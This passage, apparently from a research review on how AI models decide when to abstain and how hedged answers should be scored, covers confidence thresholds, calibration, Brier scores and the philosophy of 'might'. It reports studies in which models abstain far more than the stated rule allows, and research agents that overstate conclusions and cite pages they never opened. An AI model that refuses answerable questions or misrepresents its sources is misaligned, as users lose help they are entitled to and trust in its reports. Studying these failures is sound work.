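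GPT-4o was much too cautious at low thresholds. When it was 80% confident in an answer, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Moon reports that in the same study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A model following the rule would never abstain at that threshold, because even a random choice among four answers has a 25% chance of being right. The instructions may have encouraged abstaining, because they described the fifth option as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more useful than giving up.

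Prompt wording mattered here too. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's response in the main experiment partly reflects that choice.

They also tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing Gemma's internal activity. They found a pattern in that activity that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it while the model ran. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

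This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the decision to abstain, but Gemma's confidence only weakly predicted whether its answers were right. Abstaining more therefore did little to improve its accuracy on the questions it attempted. It got 54% of them right when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59% right when it answered only about a third.

### Punishing errors or rewarding silence

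The experiments so far stated a confidence threshold outright. An evaluator can instead announce only the points and leave the model to work out the threshold, as Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *I-CALM*. Their prompt asks for a confidence figure with each answer, announces +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and +0.4 for abstaining, and adds five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. Whenever the model abstained, they then made it guess, to see whether its answer would have been correct.

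With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of PopQA questions and got 53% of its answers wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those answers wrong. Each part of the prompt contributed. Without the request for a confidence figure, for example, the model answered just 25% of the questions and withheld many more correct answers.

Zong and colleagues report that, averaged across three models, the prompt separated errors from correct answers 28.7% better than ranking answers by stated confidence and showing the same number. Most of that gain came from one small model, Llama 3 8B. For GPT-5 mini, ranking by confidence did slightly better.

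Their test of extreme payoffs bears more directly on whether costs matter. If a correct answer earns $\alpha$, an error loses $\beta$ and an abstention earns $\gamma$, answering has the higher expected score when

$$p\alpha-(1-p)\beta>\gamma\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The table compares the threshold this implies with GPT-5 mini's actual behavior, apparently under a prompt without the five principles. "Errors withheld" is the share of the model's wrong answers, including forced guesses, that it had first declined to give.

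| Correct / wrong / abstain | Implied threshold | Errors withheld | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold barely changed how often GPT-5 mini abstained, although it should have made the model abstain on all but its surest answers. Raising the reward for abstaining a hundredfold made it abstain much more often, but not always, even though no answer could then score as high as abstaining. The model seems to have responded to the higher reward without calculating how much better abstaining had become.

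Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also found that models abstained at nearly the same rate however large the penalty for an error. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions) and school mathematics problems. Their test, RiskEval, gives no points for an abstention and varies the penalty for an error up to 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made no noticeable difference.

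The models could have scored higher by using their stated confidence to decide when to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, Wang and colleagues replaced each model's decision to answer or abstain with a rule that gave its answer only if its stated confidence was above the threshold. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash's average score improved from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5 nano's from −0.69 to −0.004. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining.

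Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on those estimates. Their figures support the second claim better than the first. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% on Humanity's Last Exam and differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. Confidence this inaccurate would lead to bad decisions even in a model that applied the rule perfectly. GPT-5 nano's improvement to almost exactly zero probably came mostly from abstaining.

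The difference in wording may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. GPT-4o and the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested were given a threshold to compare with their confidence, and they responded to it. GPT-5 mini was given only point values and responded mainly to the reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstention matters more than the size of the reward. This fits the results for the small models, whose reward also rose with the threshold. But those models were given an explicit threshold too and barely responded to it, so capability probably matters as well. A study that gave the same strong model both kinds of instruction on the same questions would help settle whether the wording matters.

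### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model is unreliable at deciding when to abstain, a separate program can decide instead. In Moon's version, the model always answers and is then asked in a second prompt whether that answer is correct. The program reads the probability the model assigns to "True" and recalibrates it against questions with known answers. If answers rated 95% are right only 60% of the time, a rating of 95% becomes 60%. The user sees the answer only if the corrected figure is above the threshold.

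Raising the threshold then cannot increase coverage, because the program does the comparison. The averages below are for the same 12 checkpoints and 500 questions.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: answered / right | Outside threshold: answered / right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% / 82% | 46% / 71% |
| 75% | 9% / 84% | 17% / 82% |
| 90% | 8% / 81% | 4% / 89% |

At 50%, the program showed many more answers, and a large enough share of them were correct for it to score clearly higher. At 75%, the difference in score was too small to separate from chance, and at 90%, both methods scored almost the same as never answering.

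These results also come from favourable conditions, because the recalibration used known answers from the test set itself, though never the answer to the question being judged. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the program showed 29% of answers at the 75% threshold and scored below the always-abstain baseline. Answers with the same self-rating were right less often on PopQA, which has harder questions. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, which is a safer mistake, and it still beat the always-abstain baseline at the 50% threshold.

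Terven and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a more elaborate method. They used 8,000 labelled examples from TriviaQA to train a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original model's answers were right. They compared this selector with a recalibrated self-assessment like Moon's on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%, using their version of the scoring rule.

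| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong when answering | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Recalibrated self-assessment | 20% | 23% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On familiar questions, the system answered more often with the selector and was wrong less often when it did. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the self-assessment filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers. On NQ-Open, both methods scored worse than abstaining on every question would have.

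Part of the shortfall came from the automatic grader, which accepted only answers that matched a reference list. After a partial human review, the selector's NQ-Open score rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell apart from the baseline.

An outside threshold suits a company that can collect labelled questions like those its users ask. In one of Moon's experiments with OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, recalibrating with 100 labelled questions left the score below the baseline, but using 200 raised it above. A general chatbot has no fixed set of questions, because its users can move to an unfamiliar subject at any time.

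### Training models to follow the threshold

A model could also be trained to make this decision itself. Moon trained the final OLMo 3 on about 2,300 TriviaQA questions with thresholds of 50% and 90% in the prompts. The training examples gave an answer only when the recalibrated self-assessment was above the threshold. The trained model abstained often, but its coverage did not fall steadily as the threshold rose. It answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 31% at 50% and 1% at 75%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt brought coverage at 75% back up to more than 90%, so the training had taught the model to abstain only in response to a particular form of prompt.

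Training on four thresholds instead of two helped considerably. Coverage fell from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost no decisions failed the monotonicity check. The model also beat the always-abstain baseline at 40% and 60%, two thresholds it had not been trained on, but not at 75%. The request for a short reply again undid the abstention. Moon ran this version only once and with more training examples, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone.

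Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, with their version of the scoring rule as the reward. The best of their four training variants cut the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered from 79% to 28%, and the error rate among those answers from 43% to 22%. Its average score was just above the baseline, at +0.009. The differences between variants were too inconsistent across repeated runs to show which training choices helped.

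The trained model had become more cautious in general, but changing the threshold had little effect. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only 2 percentage points. Coverage changed by about the same amount for a variant whose reward did not depend on the stated threshold.

The arithmetic of the training suggests one reason. Let $c_i$ be 1 if reply $i$ is correct and $a_i$ be 1 if it is an attempt, with both 0 otherwise. Its reward is $R_i=c_i-ta_i$. Training compares that with the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt:

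$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

If all $n$ replies are attempts, each reward includes the same $-t$, and the subtraction removes it. The model then gets the same feedback at a threshold of 60% as at 90%. The threshold affects learning only when the sampled replies include both abstentions and attempts, and a model that initially answers nearly everything will rarely produce both.

Penalizing errors during training can still change how much a model guesses. In earlier experiments with three open models, Terven and colleagues compared a reward that penalizes errors with one based on binary grading. When errors were also penalized at test time, the models trained with penalties scored 0.13 to 0.45 points higher in all six combinations of model and question set, but they beat the always-abstain baseline in only one.

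A developer who needs only one level of caution may not need a model that can adjust it. Moon describes a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a model trained to handle several penalties for errors responded to them only weakly, while models trained separately for one penalty each did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. A service for pharmacists could use a model trained for a single penalty. A general chatbot would need some way to tell how much caution each question calls for. These experiments supplied that level in the prompt, and they used only short questions with one settled answer.

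## Whether "possibly X" is false when X is false

In the experiments above, models could either answer or abstain. In ordinary use, a chatbot can also give its best guess with a hedge, and an evaluator must then decide what to do if the guess is wrong. Suppose again that the Port Ellery library opened in 1911 and a system replies "Possibly 1926." An evaluator could:

- ignore "possibly" and grade the date, which makes the reply false;
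- grade the claim that 1926 is possible, which is false only if the evidence rules 1926 out;
- treat the reply as no assertion at all, so that it can't be a falsehood.

Philosophers and linguists have long argued about such sentences. They call "possibly", "might" and "probably" epistemic modals when the words concern what someone knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example "Perhaps my grandmother is in Venezuela". The speaker normally means that they aren't sure where she is, not that she would be able to travel there.

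### Ignoring the hedge

SimpleQA marks an answer that contradicts the reference answer as incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". Wei and colleagues give the grader an example in which the model suggests that Obama's child may be called James, advises the user to confirm this, and warns that its information may be out of date. This reply is graded incorrect, as an unhedged "James" would be. SimpleQA likewise marks a hedged right answer as correct.

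The best argument for this rule is that the user asked about the library, and the system offered 1926 as the answer. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, show how the question affects the meaning of "probably". If someone asks who left the party and hears "Jane probably left", a natural objection is "That's false. Only Jack left." But if the question is who *probably* left, the same reply is about probability, and the natural objection is that Jane is unlikely to have left. Most questions on factual tests are of the first kind. The rule is also easy to apply, since the grader needs only the reference answer.

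Deleting the hedge before grading works badly when someone lists several possibilities. A doctor might say that a pain could be appendicitis or a kidney stone. If a grader deletes "could", the doctor has given two diagnoses, and usually at least one is false, even if the doctor was right to mention both. MacFarlane (2008), in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, makes the related point that it is reasonable to give a little credence to each of several incompatible alternatives, although all but one must be false.

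Ignoring the hedge also gives "1926" and "possibly 1926" the same grade. An evaluator can keep the difference by recording the wording separately, as two raters did for *Wrong with Confidence* (2026). They graded the content of each answer and then coded its wording as hedged ("might"), qualified ("likely") or assertive ("definitely"). Their wording codes at first had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.50. After rereading the definitions and coding the answers again, they agreed on all 359 that both had coded. However, a plain statement counts as "qualified", so "1926" and "likely 1926" get the same code.

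### Grading the claim that X is possible

A classic account of "might", which Rudin (2022), in *Asserting Epistemic Modals*, traces to the linguist Angelika Kratzer's work in 1977, makes its truth depend on a body of information. Let $i$ be the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that the information leaves open. Then

$$\text{“might } p\text{” is true relative to } i \iff p \text{ is true in at least one world in } i$$

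Suppose a system knows only that the library opened between 1905 and 1930. A 1926 opening is consistent with what it knows, so "possibly 1926" is true. If the system also knows that the library was already lending books in 1920, that rules out 1926, and "possibly 1926" is false.

People's judgements of these sentences give this account some support. Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, told 130 people about Fat Tony, a gangster who fakes his own death and plants convincing evidence of it. One expert concludes that Fat Tony is dead, while a more cautious one says only that he might be. Participants, who knew he was alive, tended to judge the first statement false but were more inclined to call the second true than false. The pattern was similar but weaker when participants said whether they agreed with Fat Tony's own judgements of the experts.

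People may still want such a statement corrected. In another of these experiments, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and George then learns from an email that Joe is in Berkeley. Participants agreed more strongly that it was appropriate for Sally to take her statement back than that it was false. When Sally said flatly that Joe *was* in Boston, the two ratings did not differ significantly. This distinction is useful for scoring because "possibly 1926" can be an answer that a system should withdraw even though it is not false.

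Later experiments have not settled the matter. Beddor and Egan report new support for the view that the truth of a "might" claim depends on what the person judging it knows, while Marques (2024) reports results against it in *Falsity and Retraction*. These studies concern how people judge human speakers, so they are indirect evidence about how people would judge a chatbot.

The main problem with this approach is that the less a system knows, the more easily its "possibly" claims count as true. Suppose a user describes a poisonous mushroom to a system that knows nothing about mushrooms, and it replies that the mushroom is possibly safe to eat. Nothing the system knows rules this out, so the claim is true on its evidence. The same reply would be false if it came from a system that knew enough to tell that the mushroom was poisonous.

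Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, raises a more technical objection. It makes sense to say "Suppose it is not raining and, for all I know, it is raining," but not "Suppose it is not raining and it might be raining." If "might" only described what someone knows, both should be equally easy to suppose. One response is that "it is not raining" and "it might be raining" contradict each other, but in standard logic this would mean that it is raining whenever it might be. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Embedding Epistemic Modals*, develop an explanation in which "might" is still about someone's knowledge. Until that dispute is settled, a scorer shouldn't assume that "possibly 1926" is only a report about the system.

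### Whose evidence counts

To grade a claim of possibility, you have to decide whose evidence matters. MacFarlane argues that it can't be only the speaker's. If you have just seen Joe in Berkeley and you overhear Sally say "For all I know, Joe's in Boston", she hasn't said anything false. But if she says "Joe might be in Boston", MacFarlane thinks it natural to conclude that she has said something false.

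Including the knowledge of everyone in the conversation doesn't solve the problem, because someone hiding in a closet or listening to a recording a year later could make the same judgement. If the claim covered what all these people knew, hardly anyone could responsibly use the word "might". MacFarlane proposes that the truth of the claim depends on what the person assessing it knows. The Fat Tony results count against the judgements that motivate this proposal, because participants knew Fat Tony was alive and still tended to accept the cautious expert's statement.

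In a test of an AI system, the evidence could be the grader's, the user's or the system's own.

If we judge "possibly X" by the grader's evidence, the hedge makes no difference to whether the answer is true. The grader has the reference answer, which rules out every date except 1911, so "possibly 1926" is false and "possibly 1911" is true.

If the user's evidence counts, the same reply can be true for one person and false for another. Someone with a photograph of the library from 1920 can rule out 1926, but someone who has never heard of Port Ellery can't. This standard won't work for a shared test unless the evidence is in the prompt. If the user pastes in a reliable town history that dates the library to 1911, "possibly 1926" is false on both the user's evidence and the system's.

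Without such a document, it's hard to say what the system's evidence includes. MacFarlane discusses an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which a salvage ship's mate makes a mistake working from an old log and says that a wreck may be in a certain bay. According to the log, the wreck is at least 30 miles further south. Although nobody knew better at the time, Hacking considers the mate's statement false because a practicable investigation would have ruled out the bay. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with a search tool could be wrong to say "possibly 1926" if a quick search would have found the date.

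MacFarlane objects that the mate could sensibly say the treasure may be here or may be further south, and then propose checking the log to rule one out. This would be strange if the unread log already determined whether each "may" was true. His example counts against Hacking's account of "may", but an evaluator could still hold a system responsible for failing to check.

Evidence can also be spread across several sources. Suppose a system retrieves one page that says the library's founder opened it in person and another that says the founder died in 1919. Neither page gives the opening date, but together they rule out 1926.

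Evans and colleagues offer a practical way to deal with this. They ask separately whether a statement is likely to be false, given everything now known, and whether an AI system could have recognised this from information it could easily access. An evaluator could test the second question by asking other systems the same thing in the same situation. If nearly all of them gave the right date or said they didn't know, "possibly" would be a poor excuse for offering 1926. This takes more work than checking a reference answer, and it won't help if all the available systems make the same mistake.

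### A rubric that treats hedges as wording

Deciding whose evidence counts is easier when a system cites its sources, because the grader can read them. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett measured how often systems that search the web and write long reports drew conclusions stronger than the cited documents justified.

Their method extracts each report's main conclusions with the hedges intact. One language-model pass searches the cited documents for support, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts each conclusion. GPT-5 then rates each conclusion from 1 (a fair summary of the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

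The judge's instructions treat a hedge as part of the claim, so it affects what evidence would refute the claim. A few failures don't refute "X can work", but one sound counterexample refutes "X always works". Refuting "X generally works" requires evidence of how common the failures are. A hedged claim can still be false. For example, "X is usually best" is compatible with X sometimes losing, but not with X often losing.

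This rubric can detect unjustified certainty, which comparison with a reference answer can't. If equally good cited sources disagreed about the library's date, a flat "1911" could get a poor score even though it is right, while "probably 1911" might get a better one. Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of questions. In every case, at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or more, meaning they lacked an important qualification or had a worse problem. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was 85% to 93%.

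Part of the reason may be that systems hadn't read the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

These judgements are much less clear-cut than checking a name or date. Two people who scored the same 73 claims gave identical scores on 58% and were within one point of each other on 96%. GPT-5 matched one of them exactly on 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched that person on only 19% and generally gave worse scores, so results from different judges aren't comparable.

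The scores aren't falsehood rates, because the judge is allowed to use only the cited documents. A false conclusion can score 1 if it accurately summarises bad sources.

### Treating a hedged sentence as no assertion

Someone who says "Jane left the party" normally presents themselves as knowing that she did. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk argues that plain statements signal knowledge by default and that a hedge overrides this signal. One piece of evidence is that "Jane left the party, perhaps, but I don't know" sounds fine, while "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds paradoxical.

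"Possibly 1926" might be a guess instead of an assertion. Benton and van Elswyk point out that a person does nothing wrong by guessing when they have only enough evidence for a guess. The best argument for leaving hedged errors out of a falsehood rate is that the system never claimed to know the date. MacFarlane discusses a related view on which "Joe might be in Boston" performs a separate speech act, a "perhapsertion", which could amount to advising the listener not to ignore a possibility. Such advice could be unhelpful, but it wouldn't be true or false.

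That view treats the hedge only as a marker of what the speaker is doing, so it needs another explanation for hedges inside longer sentences. "It is not possible that the library opened in 1911" is clearly a false claim. In "If it might rain, take an umbrella", the speaker isn't advising anyone that rain is possible, yet "might" still affects the meaning.

Even if a hedged sentence isn't an assertion, it could still be false. Benton and van Elswyk describe a traditional classification that groups guesses, predictions and conjectures with assertions as statements about how the world is, and a guess can be wrong. They also leave open whether hedged assertions are real assertions, so their work doesn't justify excluding hedged statements from a count.

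In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that hedging reduces a speaker's responsibility and changes what a listener has reason to believe. The speaker still has some responsibility, however. If a chatbot tells someone that their accountant is possibly stealing from them, and the accountant isn't, the accountant could lose a client despite the hedge.

Treating hedged answers as non-assertions would also make them hard to distinguish from abstentions. The terms are already easy to confuse. For example, Cheng and colleagues use "hedging rate" to mean the share of questions a model did not attempt. Under grading like SimpleQA's, a wrong answer preceded by "possibly" would normally count as an error and would not be included in that rate.

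### Probabilistic and unconfident claims

A hedge can state a probability or tell the listener how much to rely on the speaker. Evans and colleagues call the first kind of claim probabilistic and the second unconfident, and a claim can be one without being the other. In their example, a speaker professes to have considered all the relevant evidence and concludes that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. This claim is probabilistic but confident, because the speaker is sure of the probability while uncertain whether God exists.

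A confident probability can be too high or too low. If the records strongly support 1911, a system is mistaken if it confidently gives that date a 10% chance or gives 1926 a 90% chance. An unconfident claim, such as "I think it was 1926, but I haven't checked the records", gives the user reason to rely on it less and look elsewhere. Evans and colleagues hold that less confidence in this sense always makes a statement less likely to count as a negligent falsehood.

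"Possibly 1926" could be a statement of probability or an unconfident claim, meaning a request for less trust. If it states a probability, the evaluator has to decide what number "possibly" stands for, which the next section discusses. A request for less trust can't be too low in the way a probability can, so a scorer who treats all hedges as unconfident claims will never object to too much hedging.

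Evans and colleagues also suggest a way to score ambiguous statements: give each interpretation an accuracy score and weight it by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of users take "possibly 1926" as a tentative answer and 30% take it as a claim about what the evidence leaves open. If the first interpretation scores 0 and the second scores 1, the reply scores

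$$0.7\times 0+0.3\times 1=0.3$$

This avoids having to choose one interpretation for everybody, but someone would have to find out how users actually understand the phrase.

### Five test cases

The table compares the approaches on five replies. "Grading the full wording" means treating every qualification as part of the claim and judging the claim against evidence that the system could easily have found.

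| Reply | Facts | Ignoring the qualification | Grading the full wording | Hedges as non-assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Possibly the Eiffel Tower is in Rome." | It is in Paris | False | False | Not false |
| "1912 or 1913." | The year is 1913 | True | True | True |
| "Around 2pm." | The time is 2.10pm | False | True | True |
| "Some sources say 1926." | Two guidebooks do, but the year is 1911 | False | True | Not false |
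| A general disclaimer, then "It opened in 1926." | The year is 1911 | False | False | Depends on what the disclaimer covers |

Grading the full wording gives the most sensible verdicts here, but grading a bare "possibly" this way requires an agreed body of evidence. A test with only reference answers doesn't supply that evidence, so it is more practical to ignore the hedge. Evaluators should then state that the published figure counts wrong answers, hedged or not, and list the hedged ones separately.

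If hedges don't count as assertions, the reply "Possibly the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't count as false, which is a good reason to reject that approach. Judging the reply by the model's own knowledge is also too lenient, because a very poor model might have no information about where the tower is. Evans and colleagues would accept eccentric claims with suitable caveats. For example, they would allow a system to say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. The Eiffel Tower reply has no such caveat, so a user who didn't know better wouldn't learn how strong the evidence against it is.

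The reply "1912 or 1913" is less specific than a single date, but it isn't tentative. Benton and van Elswyk distinguish hedges from words that only make the content of a claim fuzzier. An "or" statement is true if either part is true, so this reply is true if the library opened in 1913. The SimpleQA grader would still mark it incorrect for offering a rival answer. That may be a fair way to withhold credit, but the reply shouldn't count as a falsehood. If the library opened in 1911, the reply is false because it excludes that year. "Possibly 1912, possibly 1913" doesn't exclude 1911, so it needs different treatment. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, has clearer instructions for hedged replies with several candidate answers.

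Deleting "around" from "around 2pm" turns a reasonable answer into a wrong one. The original SimpleQA rule for vague numbers avoids this, but it treats an approximate answer as no answer. A better solution is to decide in advance how close an answer must be. *SimpleQA Verified* does this by giving the grader an acceptable range with each numerical answer. The right range depends on the use, since ten minutes matters more for a train than for a parcel.

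**"Some sources say 1926"** is literally a claim about sources, and it is true if at least two of them give that date. MacFarlane compares "might" with rumours. If someone mentions a rumour that you are leaving California and you reply "That's completely false!", they can still insist that the rumour exists. But a user who asked when the library opened will probably take 1926 as the answer. A grader should check both the date and whether the sources exist, because a system that invents sources has stated a falsehood even if the date is right. Singha Roy and colleagues remove phrases such as "according to" and "studies show" before judging a conclusion. This means that a report's own conclusions are judged even when they are attributed to sources, but it would be unfair to a report that only described a disagreement.

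**A general disclaimer above confident text.** A notice that the system can make mistakes is true, but it gives the user no more reason to doubt the 1926 date than any other claim in the reply. If it turned every claim below it into a non-assertion, even an article full of errors would count as having no falsehoods. Evans and colleagues worry that users would ignore constant caveats, much as they ignore companies' terms of service. The grader should treat the notice as a separate statement about the system and grade "It opened in 1926" as an unhedged error.

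## Scoring a hedge by the confidence it expresses

An evaluator can treat "probably 1926" as a forecast, like a 70% chance of rain. The evaluator turns "probably" into a probability, checks when the library opened, and gives a worse score the further the probability was from the outcome. Marking the reply only as false or not false would discard most of the information the hedge gives the user.

### The Brier score

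The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. For each claim, let $p$ be the probability that the system expressed, and let $y$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Over $n$ claims,

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. If "probably" means 0.7, a false "probably 1926" scores 0.49, while a false "1926" with no hedge, taken as a probability of 1, scores 1.

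The squaring looks arbitrary, but it follows from the confidence thresholds described earlier, which differ between readers (95% for the plaque, 5% for brainstorming). A reader with threshold $t$ acts on a claim only if $p$ is greater than $t$, and then earns $y-t$, which are the points that Terven and colleagues use. If readers' thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average reader earns

$$\int_0^p (y-t)\,dt \;=\; yp-\frac{p^2}{2} \;=\; \frac{1}{2}\Big[y-(p-y)^2\Big]$$

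The last step works because $y$ is either 0 or 1, so $y^2=y$. The result is half of $y$ minus the claim's Brier score.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks confident and hedged answers without giving the distances between them. This formula supplies some.

| Reply | Probability | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.455 | −0.245 |
| "Possibly" | 0.3 | 0.255 | −0.045 |
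| "I don't know" | None | 0 | 0 |

A false "probably" costs about half as much as a flat falsehood, and a false "possibly" less than a tenth as much.

If a claim has probability $q$ of being true and the system states it with confidence $p$, its expected score is $pq-p^2/2$, which is highest when $p=q$. This makes the score a proper scoring rule, meaning that the system expects to score best by stating the probability it believes. A guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 0.3 on average if the system states it flatly, but gains 0.02 if the system hedges it to 20%. The system therefore has no reason to withhold a guess or present it as knowledge.

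A system could get a perfect Brier score by offering absurd dates and giving each a probability of zero. Including $y$ in the formula gives those replies a score of zero, the same as always abstaining.

The even spread of thresholds and the points are both choices. With the points in the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, which deduct $t/(1-t)$ for an error, the same average is $p$ for a true claim and $p+\ln(1-p)$ for a false one. Honest probabilities also get the best expected score under this rule, but its penalty has no limit, so one false claim at $p=1$ cancels any number of true ones. The Brier score penalises a rare confident error less, which seems acceptable for quiz questions but less so for doses of medicine.

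### Ten claims, three of them false

Suppose a system makes ten claims with the same wording and seven are true.

| Wording | Probability | Brier score | False claims, ignoring hedges | False claims, exempting hedged ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 1.0 | 0.30 | 3 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.21 | 3 in 10 | None |
| "Possibly" | 0.3 | 0.37 | 3 in 10 | None |

Neither plain count can tell "probably" from "possibly". The Brier score can, and it puts "possibly" last, behind even "certainly", because the system was right far more often than its wording suggested. When a system uses one probability $p$ throughout and a share $f$ of its claims are true, the score splits into two parts:

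$$(p-f)^2+f(1-f)$$

The first part is the error from choosing the wrong word. The second, 0.21 here, is the error from using the same word for every claim. To reduce the second part, a system has to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it said "certainly" for five of the true claims and "possibly" for the other five claims, two of which are true, its Brier score would fall to 0.125, though it would still have made three false claims.

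### What number a word stands for

The arithmetic is sound, but it uses a number that the system never gave. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined older studies from psychology and decision science into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. The table puts "certain" at 0.96, "probable" at 0.68 and "possibly" at 0.38, close to the values in the example. It also puts "don't know" at 0.43, so an evaluator needs to remove abstentions before using the table.

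People vary widely around these averages. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. For the ten claims above, the lowest reading gives a Brier score of 0.49 and the highest gives 0.25. Depending on the reading, the same system could score much worse or somewhat better than one that said "certainly" every time.

In medicine, people can read a probability word very differently from how it was meant. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such words. The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, while European guidelines for drug labels reserve the word for risks between 0.01% and 0.1%.

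Experts don't agree much better on what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described triggering an avalanche, and one took it to mean 8%. This may be because even a 10% chance of an avalanche is alarming. Official scales differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO.

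The literature reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* mostly finds that each person is fairly consistent but that people differ greatly from one another, although some studies found that one person's reading shifts with context. If that is right, an evaluator could score a claim separately for each of a sample of readers and average the results. With $m$ as the readers' mean probability and $v$ as the variance between them, the average is

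$$(m-y)^2+v$$

The system therefore receives a larger penalty for a word that readers interpret in different ways, which seems fair. If half the readers take "possible" as 10% and half as 50%, the ten claims score 0.41, compared with 0.37 if everyone takes the word as 30%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* similarly represents a hedge as a spread of probabilities instead of one number.

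Hedges also work differently across languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to express certainty or doubt while answering multiple-choice questions in five languages. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak, such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong. When it used strong wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Bilingual readers saw the openings of answers to hard geography questions and chose whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. They were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. Scoring Japanese hedges with confidence values from English would therefore exaggerate how much caution they convey.

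An answer with no hedge, such as "1926", also needs a confidence value. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so 1 is a sensible value.

A system can avoid much of this trouble by writing the number next to the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this format and others with 924 people. Patients seem to want numbers, since most people preferred them, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found on the question.

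### Whether language models read hedges as people do

A language model usually assigns the confidence scores, because nobody can ask a panel of readers about every reply. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave about the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave somewhat higher probabilities for most of the others. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

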